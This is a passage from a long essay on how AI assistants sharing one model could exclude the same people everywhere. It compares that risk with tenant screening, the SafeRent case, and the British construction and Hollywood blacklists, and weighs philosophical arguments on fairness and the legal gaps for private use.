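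All of this depends on the notice, but the CFPB found that many landlords don't consistently send one. An applicant who never gets a notice may not know that a report exists. Those who find mistakes often struggle to get them fixed, and about 4,500 of the complaints were about this. Some renters saw the same false information reappear in later reports. Even when the process works, a landlord with other applicants is unlikely to hold a flat for a month while a company investigates.

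Errors are also hard to correct once data companies have copied the records. Illinois sealed some eviction cases months after landlords filed them, which left data companies time to collect them. Liao and colleagues looked for these cases in a commercial database that landlords can use and found over 96% of them. They found only 0.4% of the cases that the court sealed from the start, during the last four months of the sealing policy.

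Dana's larger problem is that the report contains no error. Her landlord did file a case, and if the report includes both the filing and the judge's dismissal, she has nothing to dispute. Federal law generally allows companies to keep reporting the case for seven years. An experiment by So suggests that the note about the dismissal may not help her much.

Federal oversight has weakened since the CFPB's reports. In 2021 the bureau declared that matching records by name alone was illegal under the Act. In May 2025 it withdrew dozens of guidance documents, including advisory opinions and bulletins, to reduce the burden on businesses (Metrey, JD Supra). The Act itself didn't change, so tenants can still sue over a careless match, but they have less official guidance to cite. Shelterforce (2025) reported signs that the Trump administration would not help enforce the existing rules, while campaigners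 across the country were pressing for laws to seal eviction records. Weak protection matters more to some groups than others. Eviction Lab estimates that, in the places it tracks, Black renters made up 28% of renters but 39% of people named in eviction filings in 2025.

### *Louis v. SafeRent*

When a landlord rejects a tenant because of a screening score, it isn't obvious whether the landlord or the screening company made the decision. Mary Louis and Monica Douglas raised this question in a 2022 lawsuit against SafeRent, a national screening company formerly part of CoreLogic. They sued on behalf of Massachusetts tenants who used housing vouchers, government subsidies that pay part of the rent. They argued that SafeRent's score relied too heavily on credit history, ignored the vouchers, and put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage.

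SafeRent argued that it only supplied a report and that landlords made the decisions, according to ABC News' *Class action lawsuit on AI-related discrimination reaches final settlement*. The plaintiffs, supported by the US Department of Justice, said the company could still be liable because its algorithm affected who got housing. The judge let those claims go ahead. The parties then settled for $2.275 million, and the court gave final approval on November 20, 2024, without deciding whether the scores discriminated.

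For five years, SafeRent may not give landlords scores or accept-or-decline recommendations for applicants with vouchers. Landlords who request a score must certify that the applicant doesn't have a voucher, according to Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent’s $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024). The plaintiffs' lawyers at Cohen Milstein say an independent organisation must validate any new score before the company uses it after that. Landlords will still get the underlying records. The lawyers consider this an improvement because landlords will have to consider the whole record, but the landlords in So's experiment made little use of the details they had.

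### A record and a verdict

No study has measured how many tenants are unable to rent anywhere in a town because of an eviction record. The Illinois results suggest that most people with such a record still find somewhere to live.

*Asymmetrical Tenancies* (Gold, 2025) points out that landlords can buy a detailed history of a tenant, while tenants can learn much less about a landlord. Personal assistants could widen this gap. However badly the Fair Credit Reporting Act works, it lets Dana find out which company reported on her and read what it sold. If thirty landlords' assistants rank her near the bottom because of her phrasing, there may be no file for her to see or correct, even if the Act applies to those rankings, which is uncertain.

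A shared model has one advantage over a shared record. Once the record of a court case has spread to hundreds of companies, Dana may have to correct it at each one, whereas a developer could fix a bias in its model for every assistant that used the new version. But the developer would first have to learn of the bias, and it would be hard for Dana to report it if all she had was thirty unanswered messages.

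## Blacklists of workers and artists

A blacklist is a shared record that employers use to refuse particular people, whether or not the information in it is true. Dana can at least get a copy of her screening report, but employers usually keep a blacklist from the people on it. They often supply the names as well as look them up, so a blacklist is more deliberate than thirty landlords happening to use the same assistant. Blacklists in British construction and Hollywood show how such an arrangement works and what can end it.

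### The Consulting Association

Much of the evidence about the British list comes from the Scottish Affairs Committee's *Blacklisting in Employment* (2013), an interim report by MPs who questioned the man who ran the list. The list grew out of the Economic League, which had campaigned since 1919 against what its members saw as subversion. After a national strike in the early 1970s, construction companies in the League paid an extra subscription for a Services Group, which kept files on workers they considered disruptive.

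The League closed in 1993, after MPs had looked into the accuracy of its information. Ian Kerr, who had worked there since 1969, took the construction files to a new body, the Consulting Association. Its first chairman was Cullum McAlpine, a director of the builder Sir Robert McAlpine. The association bought the files for £10,000, although McAlpine told MPs that some members had objected because of the political material in them.

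Members supplied information and paid to check it. Kerr said that they paid £3,500 a year at first, plus between £1.00 and £2.20 for each name. A company with 50 applicants for 20 jobs could check them all for £110 or less in per-name fees. It faxed him the names, and if he had no card on any of them, he told the personnel department "All clear". If he had a card on someone, he gave a clerk there that name and ended the call. He then read the card to the company's main contact, usually a senior manager, who decided what to do. The clerks never learned what the applicant had supposedly done, and the lists of names were not kept past the end of the working day.

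Forty-three companies or company divisions subscribed at some point. Skanska, one of the heaviest users, estimated from its invoices that it had made about 66,000 checks. The files covered 3,213 workers, according to Eurofound, an EU research agency.

### What the cards recorded

Ian Davidson, who chaired the committee, read some of the cards and published extracts with the names removed. Many were about strikes and union posts, but one was about a man who had merely pointed out safety problems to a site manager, and another was about a person who had organised a petition about homelessness. Some entries were gossip, such as a claim that a worker's girlfriend had been in several marriages of convenience. Several cards recorded a "no" from the electricians' union, so the information didn't all come from employers. One man's card contained his personal details and his father's initials but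 nothing about his work.

The closest thing to direct evidence of systemic exclusion is a file from a dispute on London's Jubilee Line extension. It describes a worker as drawn along by events and "not in front line of action". Between 2001 and 2008, seven companies recorded that they had not employed him. Nobody has measured how many others on the list had the same experience, and Davidson's extracts are not a random sample.

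Kerr argued that this was not really a blacklist, because members made their own decisions and sometimes hired people with cards. The committee dismissed the argument as "evasive wordplay". However, such discretion can reduce the share of listed workers whom every member refuses. If ten members each hired listed workers one time in five and decided independently, all ten would refuse only about 11% of them. But building jobs are often short, so a worker who got past the check once could face it again at the next site. *Construction employment deny list*, by the ICO, the data regulator, quotes an interview in which Steve Acheson, a blacklisted electrician, said "You've got a job, then you haven't got a job".

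The committee found that workers had no right of appeal, and even a favourable finding did not remove a name. In 1977 the people who kept the files investigated a carpenter and decided he was a strong trade unionist but not a militant. They recommended that companies keep checking his references, and his card was still in the files more than 30 years later. Workers who gave false details could still be identified. One worker's card recorded that he had changed his name to get work, and another's that he had altered his National Insurance number and date of birth.

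### The raid and the settlement

In 2005 Alan Wainwright, a manager at a subsidiary of the builder Balfour Beatty, wrote to his head office alleging that it was blacklisting recruits, but his complaint achieved little at first. He resigned the following year, lost an employment tribunal case, and told the committee that he had then been unable to find work. In 2008 an article in the Guardian alerted the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. The ICO traced Kerr to an office in Droitwich and raided it in February 2009.

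The raid ended the association, but the penalties were small. Kerr was fined £5,000, which Sir Robert McAlpine paid, and the ICO ordered 14 companies to stop using the database. Most people on the list still didn't know they were on it. About 2,400 people phoned the ICO to ask, and by 2013 it had matched 198 of them to a card, or 6% of the names on the list.

Workers who knew they had been blacklisted did not always win their cases. Dave Smith had a 36-page file that he said was entirely about safety, according to Hazards' *All fired up* (2009). He took Carillion to a tribunal, and the company accepted that he had been blacklisted. He lost because a subcontractor, not Carillion, had employed him.

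Group claims in the High Court were more successful. In 2016 the companies settled with three unions and a law firm for about £31 million in total, or roughly £45,000 for each of 695 people, not counting legal costs (Hazards, 2016). The Herald reported that the companies' barrister offered "sincere and unreserved apologies" while workers in the courtroom tried to shout him down. GMB's *Apology for blacklisted workers* (2016) puts the number of claimants at 771, less than a quarter of the people on the list.

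Regulations against blacklists took effect on 2 March 2010, according to Brightmine's *Government brings blacklisting Regulations into force*. They prohibit anyone from compiling, using, selling or supplying a list of union members or activists in order to discriminate against them. Workers who lose a job or an offer because of such a list can complain to a tribunal. The government plans to extend the ban in 2027 to lists generated by AI and to lists compiled for another purpose but later used to discriminate, according to DWF's *A new era of industrial relations under the Employment Rights Act 2025*. The rules will still concern union blacklisting, so they wouldn't help a prospective tenant rejected by thirty landlords' AI assistants because of how they phrased their messages.

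### Hollywood's many lists

Hollywood had no equivalent of Kerr's office. In October 1947 the US Congress's House Un-American Activities Committee (HUAC) held hearings on communism in the film industry. Ten witnesses refused to answer its questions. The House cited them for contempt, and their studios fired them.

Accusations became much more common from about 1950. *McCarthyism, Media, and Political Repression* (Tan and Wang, 2024) collects names from four main sources. HUAC's hearings between 1951 and 1954 produced 324 names, many of them from witnesses who could clear themselves only by naming others. *Red Channels*, a 1950 pamphlet by three former FBI men, listed 151 people in broadcasting. The other two sources were articles in a veterans' magazine and a Catholic monthly. The accusers relied on evidence such as letterheads, newspaper clippings and signatures on advertisements criticising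 HUAC.

An accusation of communist sympathies had no legal force, and studios could have ignored it. Tan and Wang estimated its effect on careers by comparing accused actors with former co-stars who were similar in age, sex and experience. The two groups had similar careers before 1950. From 1950 to 1954, the accused actors made about one fewer appearance a year on average. The gap was widest in 1954, at 2.15 appearances, compared with an average of 1.45 appearances a year for the whole sample. It had closed by 1957.

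Almost all of the loss was in television. Tan and Wang counted each episode separately, so losing a part in one series could count as many lost appearances. Unlike Kerr's association, Hollywood offered a way off the list. Actors who cooperated with HUAC suffered a smaller setback, which was no longer statistically significant after a year.

### Losing work because of a colleague

Suspicion also seems to have spread to people whom nobody had accused. In *Stained Red* (American Sociological Review, 2010), Elizabeth Pontikes, Giacomo Negro and Hayagreeva Rao studied artists' employment in American feature films from 1945 to 1960. They looked at artists whose former co-workers were later blacklisted. Because the listing came after the work, these artists had not chosen to work with someone already notorious.

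An artist's chance of finding work fell by 13% after a former co-worker was blacklisted, even if they had shared only one film, according to a summary by Stanford GSB (2010), where Rao taught. The drop was 20% for actors who had worked with a writer who was later blacklisted, but only 9% for Oscar winners. These are relative changes, so a 13% drop would have reduced a 40% chance of work to about 35%.

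Artists who worked with future blacklist members may have shared their politics and could have lost work for that reason alone. This explanation fits the result for writers less well, because actors seldom choose who writes the script.

Tan and Wang doubt that co-stars suffered much. They reasoned that if association did harm, people who had worked with a future-accused actor several times should have suffered more than people who had done so once. They found no sign of this. But if one shared film does all the damage, as Pontikes and colleagues found, a test for extra harm from extra films would miss it. The two studies also differed in the work they measured: one covered feature films, and the other found losses mainly in television. Some harm to colleagues is likely, but its size is uncertain.

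Blacklisted artists' colleagues may also have stayed under suspicion for longer than the artists themselves. Negro, Williams and colleagues (2021) found that as the blacklist weakened, having worked with a listed artist came to hurt people more than having been on the list. They suggest that employers corrected for the prejudice they knew they had against listed artists, but didn't notice that they were still avoiding those artists' associates.

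### Why so few employers broke ranks

When employers all refuse to hire the same person, each has a reason to hire that person anyway. If nine studios won't hire a good screenwriter, the tenth can hire her without competition. Economists sometimes argue that groundless discrimination should disappear for this reason.

In Hollywood, fear of a backlash outweighed the gain from hiring accused people. Tan and Wang found no fall in revenue or ticket prices for films that involved people named in *Red Channels* and came out within six weeks of the pamphlet. When General Foods dropped the actress Jean Muir from a show it sponsored, it commissioned a poll of the public's reaction. Fewer than 40% of respondents had heard of her, and fewer than 3% of those connected her case with the company. Sponsors avoided accused performers anyway. One producer testified, "We quarantine everybody in the book."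 A lawyer explained that banks wouldn't lend money for films with listed people in them, because groups had threatened to picket the cinemas. A studio that wanted to hire them therefore needed a bank that would lend despite the threats.

Live theatre was less exposed to boycotts, and blacklisting was rare there. Schwartz (1999) reports that the actors' union and the New York theatres' association agreed not to blacklist anyone and kept to the agreement.

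Some studios secretly broke the blacklist by buying scripts under false names. This didn't help actors, who couldn't hide their faces, and writers needed somebody else to attend meetings in their place. The journalist John Cogley, whom Tan and Wang quote, wrote that this black market was open only to the best talent.

In a review of two books on the period, Steinman dates the first open break in the blacklist to January 1960, when the director Otto Preminger announced that Dalton Trumbo, one of the ten men fired in 1947, had written his film *Exodus*. The average accused actor had recovered by then, in a process that began around 1954, when televised hearings damaged Senator Joseph McCarthy, the best-known anti-communist campaigner. Open defection therefore seems to have followed the decline in fear more than it caused it. Lawsuits also came late. The broadcaster John Henry Faulk won his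 case against AWARE, a group that publicised accusations, only in 1962.

British construction companies had a different reason to go along with their list. Hiring a listed electrician gained a company one worker but risked a strike, which could delay the whole project and trigger penalty payments. Companies did make exceptions, including for people whom somebody at the company knew. One company turned a worker down in August 2005, and he asked a friend, a project manager, to find out why. The friend said the worker was punctual, hard-working and one of the best on site. The company decided to "note and monitor" him.

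Employers may also refuse people without weighing the risk so carefully. A study described in OnLabor's *Criminal Records Exclusion, Rational Discrimination, and Ban the Box* found that employers' aversion to criminal records reflected a general stigma, not just an effort to manage risk. Competition can't be relied on to correct such refusals when every employer shares the same aversion.

### What assistants do without an agreement

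| | Consulting Association | Hollywood blacklist | Assistants that share a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Keeping out union activists and "troublemakers" | Avoiding controversy over communism | No shared aim; each assistant works for its own user |
| Central file | About 3,200 cards in one office | Several published lists | None needed |
| Secrecy | Deliberate | Public names, unofficial refusals | Users themselves may not know whom the assistant ranked low |
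| Duration | More than 30 years for some cards | About seven years for the average accused actor | Until the model changes, or longer if its successor has the same leaning |
| Appeal | None | Cooperating with HUAC | None, though a judged person can reword a message |

The most important difference is that exclusion through a shared AI assistant can happen without anyone wanting it. The construction companies paid for their list, reported names to it and kept quiet about it, while the thirty landlords did none of these things.

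In some ways this helps the woman looking for a flat. Nobody is pursuing her, whereas builders who changed their names found the change recorded on their cards. She can also reword her message, and neither banks nor picketers will punish a landlord who replies to her. A shared refusal that nobody enforces should be easier to break, and a single landlord can break it by reading his own messages.

But an agreement also leaves evidence. The Consulting Association had invoices, cards that the ICO could seize, and members whom workers could sue. Assistants may leave no file and no identifiable wrongdoer, so investigators would have to test the model with invented enquiries. That would at least be easier than testing Kerr's office, which only members could query.

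The blacklists also had limited reach because somebody had to notice a worker, consider him a nuisance and report him. The association had cards on about 3,200 people, while Skanska alone had more than 90,000 people working on its sites in 2008. Assistants judge everyone who writes, with almost no extra effort, including people nobody has ever considered a nuisance.

The blacklists mostly punished actual or suspected conduct. People who had publicly opposed HUAC were 27 to 32 percentage points more likely to be accused, and an activist who stopped getting work could often guess why. Such a blacklist can also frighten other workers out of reporting a dangerous site, which a model's bias against certain phrasing would not do. But someone rejected for their phrasing has no conduct to defend or give up.

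Assistants could spread suspicion by association if they looked up a person's contacts or found a hostile web page that named a colleague. Nobody has measured whether they do. The Hollywood research suggests that a developer that trains a model not to penalise a criminal record should also test how the model treats someone who mentions a brother in prison.

### Whether a user gains by looking past the verdict

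A private user usually has less reason than a studio to reconsider someone whom others refuse. Studios could judge a blacklisted writer by earlier films, whereas a landlord has only the message that the assistant ranked low and doesn't know that other landlords have ignored its sender. He also needs just one tenant, so if the assistant's top five include someone suitable 95% of the time, reading the other thirty-five messages can help him in only one case out of twenty. He has more reason to spend an hour reading them if the flat has stood empty for a month and he is losing rent. A low-ranked applicant therefore has the best chance of being reconsidered where flats are hard to let, although applicants need that help least there.

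Users have a stronger reason to ignore their assistants' recommendations in dating. Suppose ten men's assistants all recommend the same woman, who has time to meet one of them. Each man has a one-in-ten chance of a date. He would do better to approach someone ranked lower who would certainly say yes, unless he values a date with the first woman more than ten times as highly. The more closely the assistants agree, the more he gains by ignoring them. But he would have to know how many other men had received the same recommendation, and probably only the company that runs the assistants could tell him.

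The incentive almost disappears with letters, because nobody competes with Anne for Terry's company and searching her discarded mail is still not worth her time. The person most likely to overrule an assistant is someone who already knows the sender, as the project manager knew the worker he vouched for, but a stranger is writing to someone who doesn't know them.

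## Whether exclusion by many separate choices is unfair

If users seldom overrule their assistants, a person whom a shared model ranks low will stay excluded. This harms her, but harming someone doesn't always wrong them. When forty people enquire about a landlord's only flat, he disappoints thirty-nine of them and ordinarily wrongs none. It is harder to say what changes when thirty landlords reject the same person for the same poor reason.

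### An arbitrary refusal, once and everywhere

Creel and Hellman begin by claiming that an arbitrary refusal by one employer or lender wrongs nobody. After considering several meanings of "arbitrary", they use it to describe a method of choosing that serves the chooser's own aims badly. A manager who wants good staff but interviews only people in purple shoelaces is arbitrary in this sense. To show that she had wronged him, a rejected applicant would have to argue that she owed it to him to pursue her own interests more efficiently, and Creel and Hellman see no reason to believe she has such a duty.

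They allow exceptions. An employer who rejects someone because of race does wrong, even if the rejection is good for business. An employer may also wrong applicants by ignoring criteria she has announced. So a landlord who advertises a flat as "first come, first served" and then lets an AI assistant rank the enquiries by their wording may wrong the first person who wrote, but only because the landlord broke his word.

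Creel and Hellman then suppose that many employers use the same arbitrary tool, which marks down all Williams College graduates because the few in its training data happened to be terrible employees. Williams graduates can apply elsewhere if only one firm uses the tool, but if most firms do, the graduates lose access to a large part of working life. A harm that serious needs a justification, and an arbitrary tool has none because it doesn't even help the firms that use it. A tool that picks staff well has some justification, but the firms' convenience may not excuse shutting a person out of a whole sector.

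The argument depends mainly on the claim that broad exclusion needs justifying, which Creel and Hellman assert more than they defend. They say that many moral theories would object to such exclusion, for example because it limits a person's autonomy or leaves her among the worst off, and that a full defence would take an article or a book. They add that the complaint is stronger when a larger share of decision-makers use the tool and when what they control is more important. By this standard, a person who gets no reply from thirty landlords in a small town has a serious complaint, unlike someone who gets no reply from thirty book clubs.

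It is also unclear how thirty refusals can add up to a wrong if none of them wrongs anyone. Creel offers an answer in an unpublished manuscript, which Hedden and Raghavan summarise, based on contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's theory that an arrangement is wrong if someone affected by it could reasonably reject the principles behind it. On this view, a person can accept that each landlord was free to refuse her and still object to the system that made them all refuse. Creel thinks her objection succeeds if a feasible alternative would impose little burden and would reduce systemic exclusion rather than just move it to other people. That last condition is hard to meet when there are more people than flats, because every system then leaves somebody without one.

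### Bottlenecks

Jain, Creel and colleagues reach a similar conclusion using the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin's theory of bottlenecks. A bottleneck is a narrow place that people must pass through to reach an opportunity. Fishkin discusses the philosopher Bernard Williams's imaginary society, in which warriors get all the good things in life and a contest at age sixteen decides who becomes one. Warriors' children have better food and training, so the contest is unfair. But even if every child went to an equally good warrior academy from birth, a gifted musician with no talent for the javelin would still have no route to a good life.

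Jain and colleagues judge a bottleneck by its severity and its legitimacy. A bottleneck is more severe when it affects more people and opportunities and when it controls them more strictly. For example, an assistant that deletes a message is stricter than one that ranks it low. Legitimacy depends on how good the bottleneck's justification is. Like Fishkin, Jain and colleagues would deal with severe bottlenecks first, and they think severity alone can justify intervening even when a bottleneck is legitimate.

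Jain and colleagues don't object to a single algorithm as such. In another imaginary society, one algorithm decides everything, but it gives 99% of people a good life and changes each year so that a different 1% miss out. They accept that this society has the kind of variety that matters, because many sorts of people get repeated chances at things they value. Ten different algorithms that all favoured the same small group would not provide that variety. If they are right, a town's landlords could switch from one supplier's assistants to five without reducing the moral problem, and a single supplier could reduce it by releasing new models that favour different applicants.

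### Whether everyone should have a chance

One possible defense of separate judgments is that they give more people a chance, whereas a shared ranking decides everything at once. Creel counts an applicant as having had a chance only if the algorithm passes her on to a human. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a sports team that misses the playoffs still began the season with a chance of winning the championship. But a team knows what counts as a goal, while the woman writing to landlords doesn't know that her phrasing counts. She therefore has a chance mostly in the sense that nobody has yet seen how the model will rank her.

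The philosopher John Broome holds that when people have equal claims to something that can't be divided, fairness requires giving them equal chances of getting it. If two patients equally need the last dose of a drug, for example, a doctor should toss a coin. When claims are unequal, Broome thinks each person's chance should be proportional to the strength of their claim, because it would be implausible for someone to have no chance at all when her claim was only slightly weaker. Hedden and Raghavan note that he gives no further argument for this, and suggest that fairness might instead require giving the good to whoever has the strongest claim. Job applicants differ in merit, so this view would favour ranking them over holding a lottery.

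Hedden and Raghavan add that even if Broome is right, spreading chances can make a system less fair. Suppose two people's claims entitle them to chances of 90% and 10%. A ranking that always picks the first person gives them 100% and 0%, so each is 10 percentage points from the fair chance. A coin toss gives both a chance but leaves each 40 points away. They compare the mistake to closing soup kitchens because a perfectly just society wouldn't have any.

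The example works because the claims are very unequal. If the fair chances were 51% and 49%, the ranking would be off by 49 points and the coin toss by only one. For two people, the ranking is closer to fair than the coin toss only when the person with the stronger claim deserves a chance above 75%. Separate judges tend to favour the stronger applicant, so they usually come closer to fairness than a coin toss, which would raise that threshold. The reply therefore helps defend a shared ranking against complaints from people with much weaker claims, but does little to answer people whose claims are nearly equal.

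### Just below every cut-off

Suppose thirty landlords' assistants share a model that scores enquirers out of 100, and each landlord offers a viewing to anyone who scores at least 70. A woman who scores 69 gets no viewings, while a man who scores 71 gets thirty. Bambauer, Zarsky and Mayer observe in *When a Small Change Makes a Big Difference* that it intuitively seems unfair for an algorithm to treat two people very differently because of a slight difference between them, though they say that nobody has yet properly defined or explained the problem. Any landlord with a cut-off treats somebody this way, but when the landlords share a model, the same woman is turned down by all thirty.

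She has a good case. If the model's scores are typically off by five points and nothing else distinguishes the two enquirers, the man has only about a 61% chance of being the better tenant. Broome would give them nearly equal chances. Creel and Hellman couldn't call the cut-off arbitrary, since it may serve the landlords well overall, but that 61% is a weak justification for excluding her entirely in his favour. She also seems to have the stronger claim under Creel's contractualist test, because the landlords would lose almost nothing if a few of them saw her.

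Hedden and Raghavan could answer that if she gets a flat, someone else near the line goes without, and that person's claim is about as good as hers. This shows that nobody owes her a particular flat, but not that she should lose every time. The answer is also weaker for viewings, because a landlord can usually fit in one more viewing.

In practice, small differences between landlords and chance variation in the scores will probably get her a viewing somewhere, but they won't help a man who scores 20. He can't argue that he was nearly as good as the people who got viewings, so he has to show that the score is wrong, or that nobody should be excluded so completely, even for a sound reason.

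### Friends and partners

People's private choices are subject to weaker standards than the decisions of employers and landlords. A woman may decline a second date because she dislikes the man's laugh, and he has no right to an explanation. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that we may avoid people we think badly of, because we have a right to choose our company, and that we may even have a duty to warn others against them. But he also feared that society's disapproval could oppress a person more thoroughly than the law, since it leaves fewer ways to escape.

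The liberty to choose one's friends does less harm when tastes vary. Suppose each person would befriend only one newcomer in twenty. If their tastes are independent, a newcomer who meets fifty people has a 92% chance of finding at least one who wants to be friends. If they are just as choosy but all have the same taste, 5% of newcomers find fifty willing friends and 95% find none.

The philosopher Kimberley Brownlee examines such situations in *Ethical Dilemmas of Sociability* (2016). Andy may be safer and more contented if he shuns Jo, but if everyone shuns her, they all lose, and Jo suffers most. The others miss whatever she would have given them as a friend or neighbour, and long isolation may leave her needing more help and able to offer less. Brownlee compares this to the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of fishermen who each catch more with a larger net until together they have emptied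 the sea. She concludes only that it is better if not everyone avoids Jo, not that everyone must befriend her.

Brownlee accepts that control over whose company we keep matters for self-respect, autonomy and well-being. But she gives priority to a right she defended in an earlier paper, *A Human Right against Social Deprivation*. Social deprivation here means a persistent lack of minimally supportive human contact, as in solitary confinement. She argues that isolation damages the mental and physical abilities people need to use their other rights. She also thinks that people keep this right when they behave badly, just as they keep the right to a fair trial.

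In reply to the objection that such a right would force people into company they don't want, Brownlee compares it with the right to basic subsistence. Most people can meet their own social needs with little intervention, but society has a duty to those who can't. This leaves individual liberty largely intact. If Andy lost his right to avoid Jo once everybody else had avoided her, he would have a duty that the others escaped only because they avoided her sooner. It makes more sense to say that Andy may still decline and that the community has to find Jo some company.

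The right also guarantees only enough human contact for a decent life, which doesn't require a romantic partner or an answer to every letter. Terry isn't socially deprived merely because Anne's assistant threw his letter away. He might be if assistants also discarded his messages to neighbours, clubs and old colleagues, and he had nobody else.

Assistants raise a further difficulty for defenders of free association. Mill's argument protects a person's own choice of company, but Anne never chose to avoid Terry. She chose a scam filter, which excluded him because of how the model read his letter. Her liberty covers her decision to use the filter and any instructions she gives it. It extends much less well to a leaning in the model that she doesn't know about and might dislike if she did. So even if people may refuse a stranger for almost any reason, a developer can't simply appeal to that liberty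 to justify exclusions based on what its model picked up in training.

### The case for shared judgment

Some people, such as fraudsters, should be refused everywhere. Suppose 10,000 strangers each approach thirty households in turn, and 50 of the strangers are fraudsters. Each household's assistant catches a fraudster 90% of the time and wrongly rejects an honest person 1% of the time. If no one shares warnings, the fraudsters cheat about 150 households whether the assistants judge separately or identically. When the judgments are identical, five fraudsters cheat all thirty households they approach and the rest cheat none.

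If the first victim's warning reaches every other household and puts the fraudster out of business, separate judgments still leave about 48 victims, because about 48 fraudsters succeed once. Identical judgments leave only five victims, because 45 fraudsters never succeed and the other five succeed once. But identical judgments also give about 100 honest people thirty refusals each, which happens to practically nobody when judgments are separate.

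| | Households cheated | Honest people whom everyone refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Separate judgments, no warnings | 150 | 0 |
| Identical judgments, no warnings | 150 | 100 |
| Separate judgments, shared warnings | 48 | 0 |
| Identical judgments, shared warnings | 5 | 100 |

Most of the protection in this example comes from sharing evidence, which households can do while judging for themselves. Gaining the rest harms honest strangers, which hardly seems worth it to prevent small frauds. It could be worth it to prevent violence, because a dangerous man needs to get past only one assistant, and a later warning can't undo the first attack. This assumes that the warnings are true. A false one, like the forum post about Terry, would exclude an honest person even if every assistant judged separately.

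Consistent standards can also be fairer than the prejudices they replace. Hedden and Raghavan cite research showing that hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with non-native accents, so an applicant with a foreign accent may face the same prejudice at every firm even without software. These biases are exceptions to the pattern Creel describes in an abstract for MIT's *AI4Society Seminar* (2025), where human mistakes are "typically heterogenous" and a person whom one manager misjudges can hope for better from the next. If firms shared an algorithm, investigators could look for such bias in one ranking, which is easier than untangling the effects of many separate rankings.

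*Worse Than Human?*, a law review article, reports that consumers in its study preferred an algorithm to a human decision-maker in a range of representative scenarios, largely because of cost, speed and accuracy. But a person who prefers an algorithm for one loan application may not want the same algorithm to decide all of them.

Human judges can ask questions, an advantage that a fixed standard may lack. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, describes research by Kiviat, Greene and Yoon on how landlords treat flaws in a tenant's history. Landlords overlooked problems more easily when they thought the tenant was not at fault or had reformed, or when the problem was unrelated to renting. Small landlords asked applicants about their reasons. Larger ones decided beforehand, with their screening companies, which flaws should count, and often ignored medical debt. A shared standard can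 therefore include some forgiveness, but only for circumstances that its writers foresaw and that appear in the file.

### Justified, mistaken and unpopular grounds

If a man has repeatedly advertised flats he doesn't own and kept the deposits, every assistant has good grounds to discard his next advertisement, and the more of them that do so the better. But those grounds don't justify refusing him a doctor's appointment or, if Brownlee is right, leaving him without any human company.

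In Creel and Hellman's example, a lender refuses Jane Doe because its data show an earlier bankruptcy, though she has never been bankrupt. Ten lenders with the same data could each act reasonably and still exclude her for no good reason. The Williams graduates are also victims of a mistake. Their files are accurate, but the tool draws the wrong conclusion from where they went to college.

People may also reject someone for a trait that he really has and that is harmless but unpopular. For example, a man might talk about little except old bus timetables. Most people who meet him understand him correctly and don't want to spend a second evening with him. He may be lonely, but none of them has wronged him. If assistants learned to rank him low as a dinner guest, they would be following their users' real tastes. But it would be a mistake to rank him lower as a tenant because of the same dislike,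 since his interest in timetables doesn't affect whether he pays rent.

### When bad luck becomes a wrong

*What Can Agents Reasonably Endorse?* discusses IMPACT, a system that led to the firing of teachers. The paper points out that firing a teacher harms her without necessarily wronging her, and argues that it does wrong her if the decision rests on a system she could not reasonably endorse. The woman who hears nothing from thirty landlords could make a similar complaint only if several things were true.

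For her exclusion to be unfair, the shared model must have made a difference. If most enquirers in the town get thirty refusals because flats are scarce, she has had the same bad luck as they have. She would need evidence that landlords using other models, or reading enquiries themselves, would have answered her more often. She must also have lost nearly all of something important for a considerable time.

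The reason for the refusals then has to be weighed against that whole loss. An awkward opening line might be reason enough for one busy landlord to read someone else's message first, but it is not nearly enough to keep a person out of every flat in town. A history of wrecking flats might be, at least for a few years. Creel and Hellman's argument is strongest here, because each landlord sees only his own small refusal and nobody has to justify their combined effect.

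There must also have been a better arrangement that was reasonably practical and didn't simply pass her exclusion on to somebody with an equal claim. Without one, the outcome may be sad but not unjust. And if it was a wrong, somebody must have been able to prevent it. The landlords probably weren't, since none of them could see what the others' assistants were doing, but the model's developer might have been. Before anyone could reasonably have discovered that the model marked her down for her phrasing, her exclusion was mostly bad luck. Once the developer has found the problem in a test and decided not to fix it, she has a complaint against the developer.

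## Laws and designs that could limit exclusion

A developer that knows its model marks people down for their phrasing may owe them a remedy, but few laws would require one. Laws on discrimination and personal data mostly bind institutions and leave private individuals free to choose whom they associate with. They also tend to examine one decision-maker at a time, so if thirty landlords reject the same person, each can truthfully say that he turned down one enquiry. *When hiring algorithms think alike* (2026), a note by the law firm CMS on the Pymetrics study, says that existing accountability rules focus on individual employers and don't suit a case in which every employer's tool reaches the same conclusion.

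### Exemptions for private life

The EU's main data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), exempts individuals' purely personal or household activities. Anne can therefore keep notes on strangers and let an assistant sort their letters without telling them. But in 2014 the EU's Court of Justice refused the exemption to a man whose home security camera also filmed the street, and a landlord who lets flats for income would probably not qualify either.

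The exemption also doesn't cover companies that supply the tools for private use. In principle, Terry could ask the company behind Anne's assistant what it holds about him. But the company could answer that it handles her mail only on her instructions and refer him to Anne, who has no duty to reply.

The GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone. In a 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can be such a decision if lenders rely heavily on the score. A tenant could argue that an AI assistant's ranking of applicants is also a decision when landlords read only the top five names. The effect of an unanswered letter, however, would rarely be significant enough for the restriction to apply.

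The EU Artificial Intelligence Act has a similar gap, because its *Article 2* exempts people who use AI in a purely personal, non-professional activity from the duties it places on organisations that use AI. Lawmakers knew that outsiders could be affected, since they wrote in *Recital 13* of the preamble (reproduced by DATUREX, 2024) that using a system "may affect persons other than the deployer". The companies that make assistants still have duties, such as making sure that people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system. That rule helps a caller questioned by a phone assistant, but not Terry, whose letter an assistant reads silently.

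American courts have protected private choice even when a company organises it. Roommate.com, a website for people sharing homes, required users to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and let them choose flatmates on that basis. Two fair housing groups sued, but in 2012 a federal appeals court ruled that the Fair Housing Act doesn't cover the choice of a flatmate, partly because the home is private and a flatmate can affect one's safety. Because the users' choices were lawful, the website could lawfully help them choose.

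The developer of an assistant that helps users choose flatmates could cite the Roommate.com ruling, and might try to extend it to dating. The comparison is imperfect because Roommate.com's users chose their own criteria, while a model may apply a preference that its user never expressed and wouldn't want.

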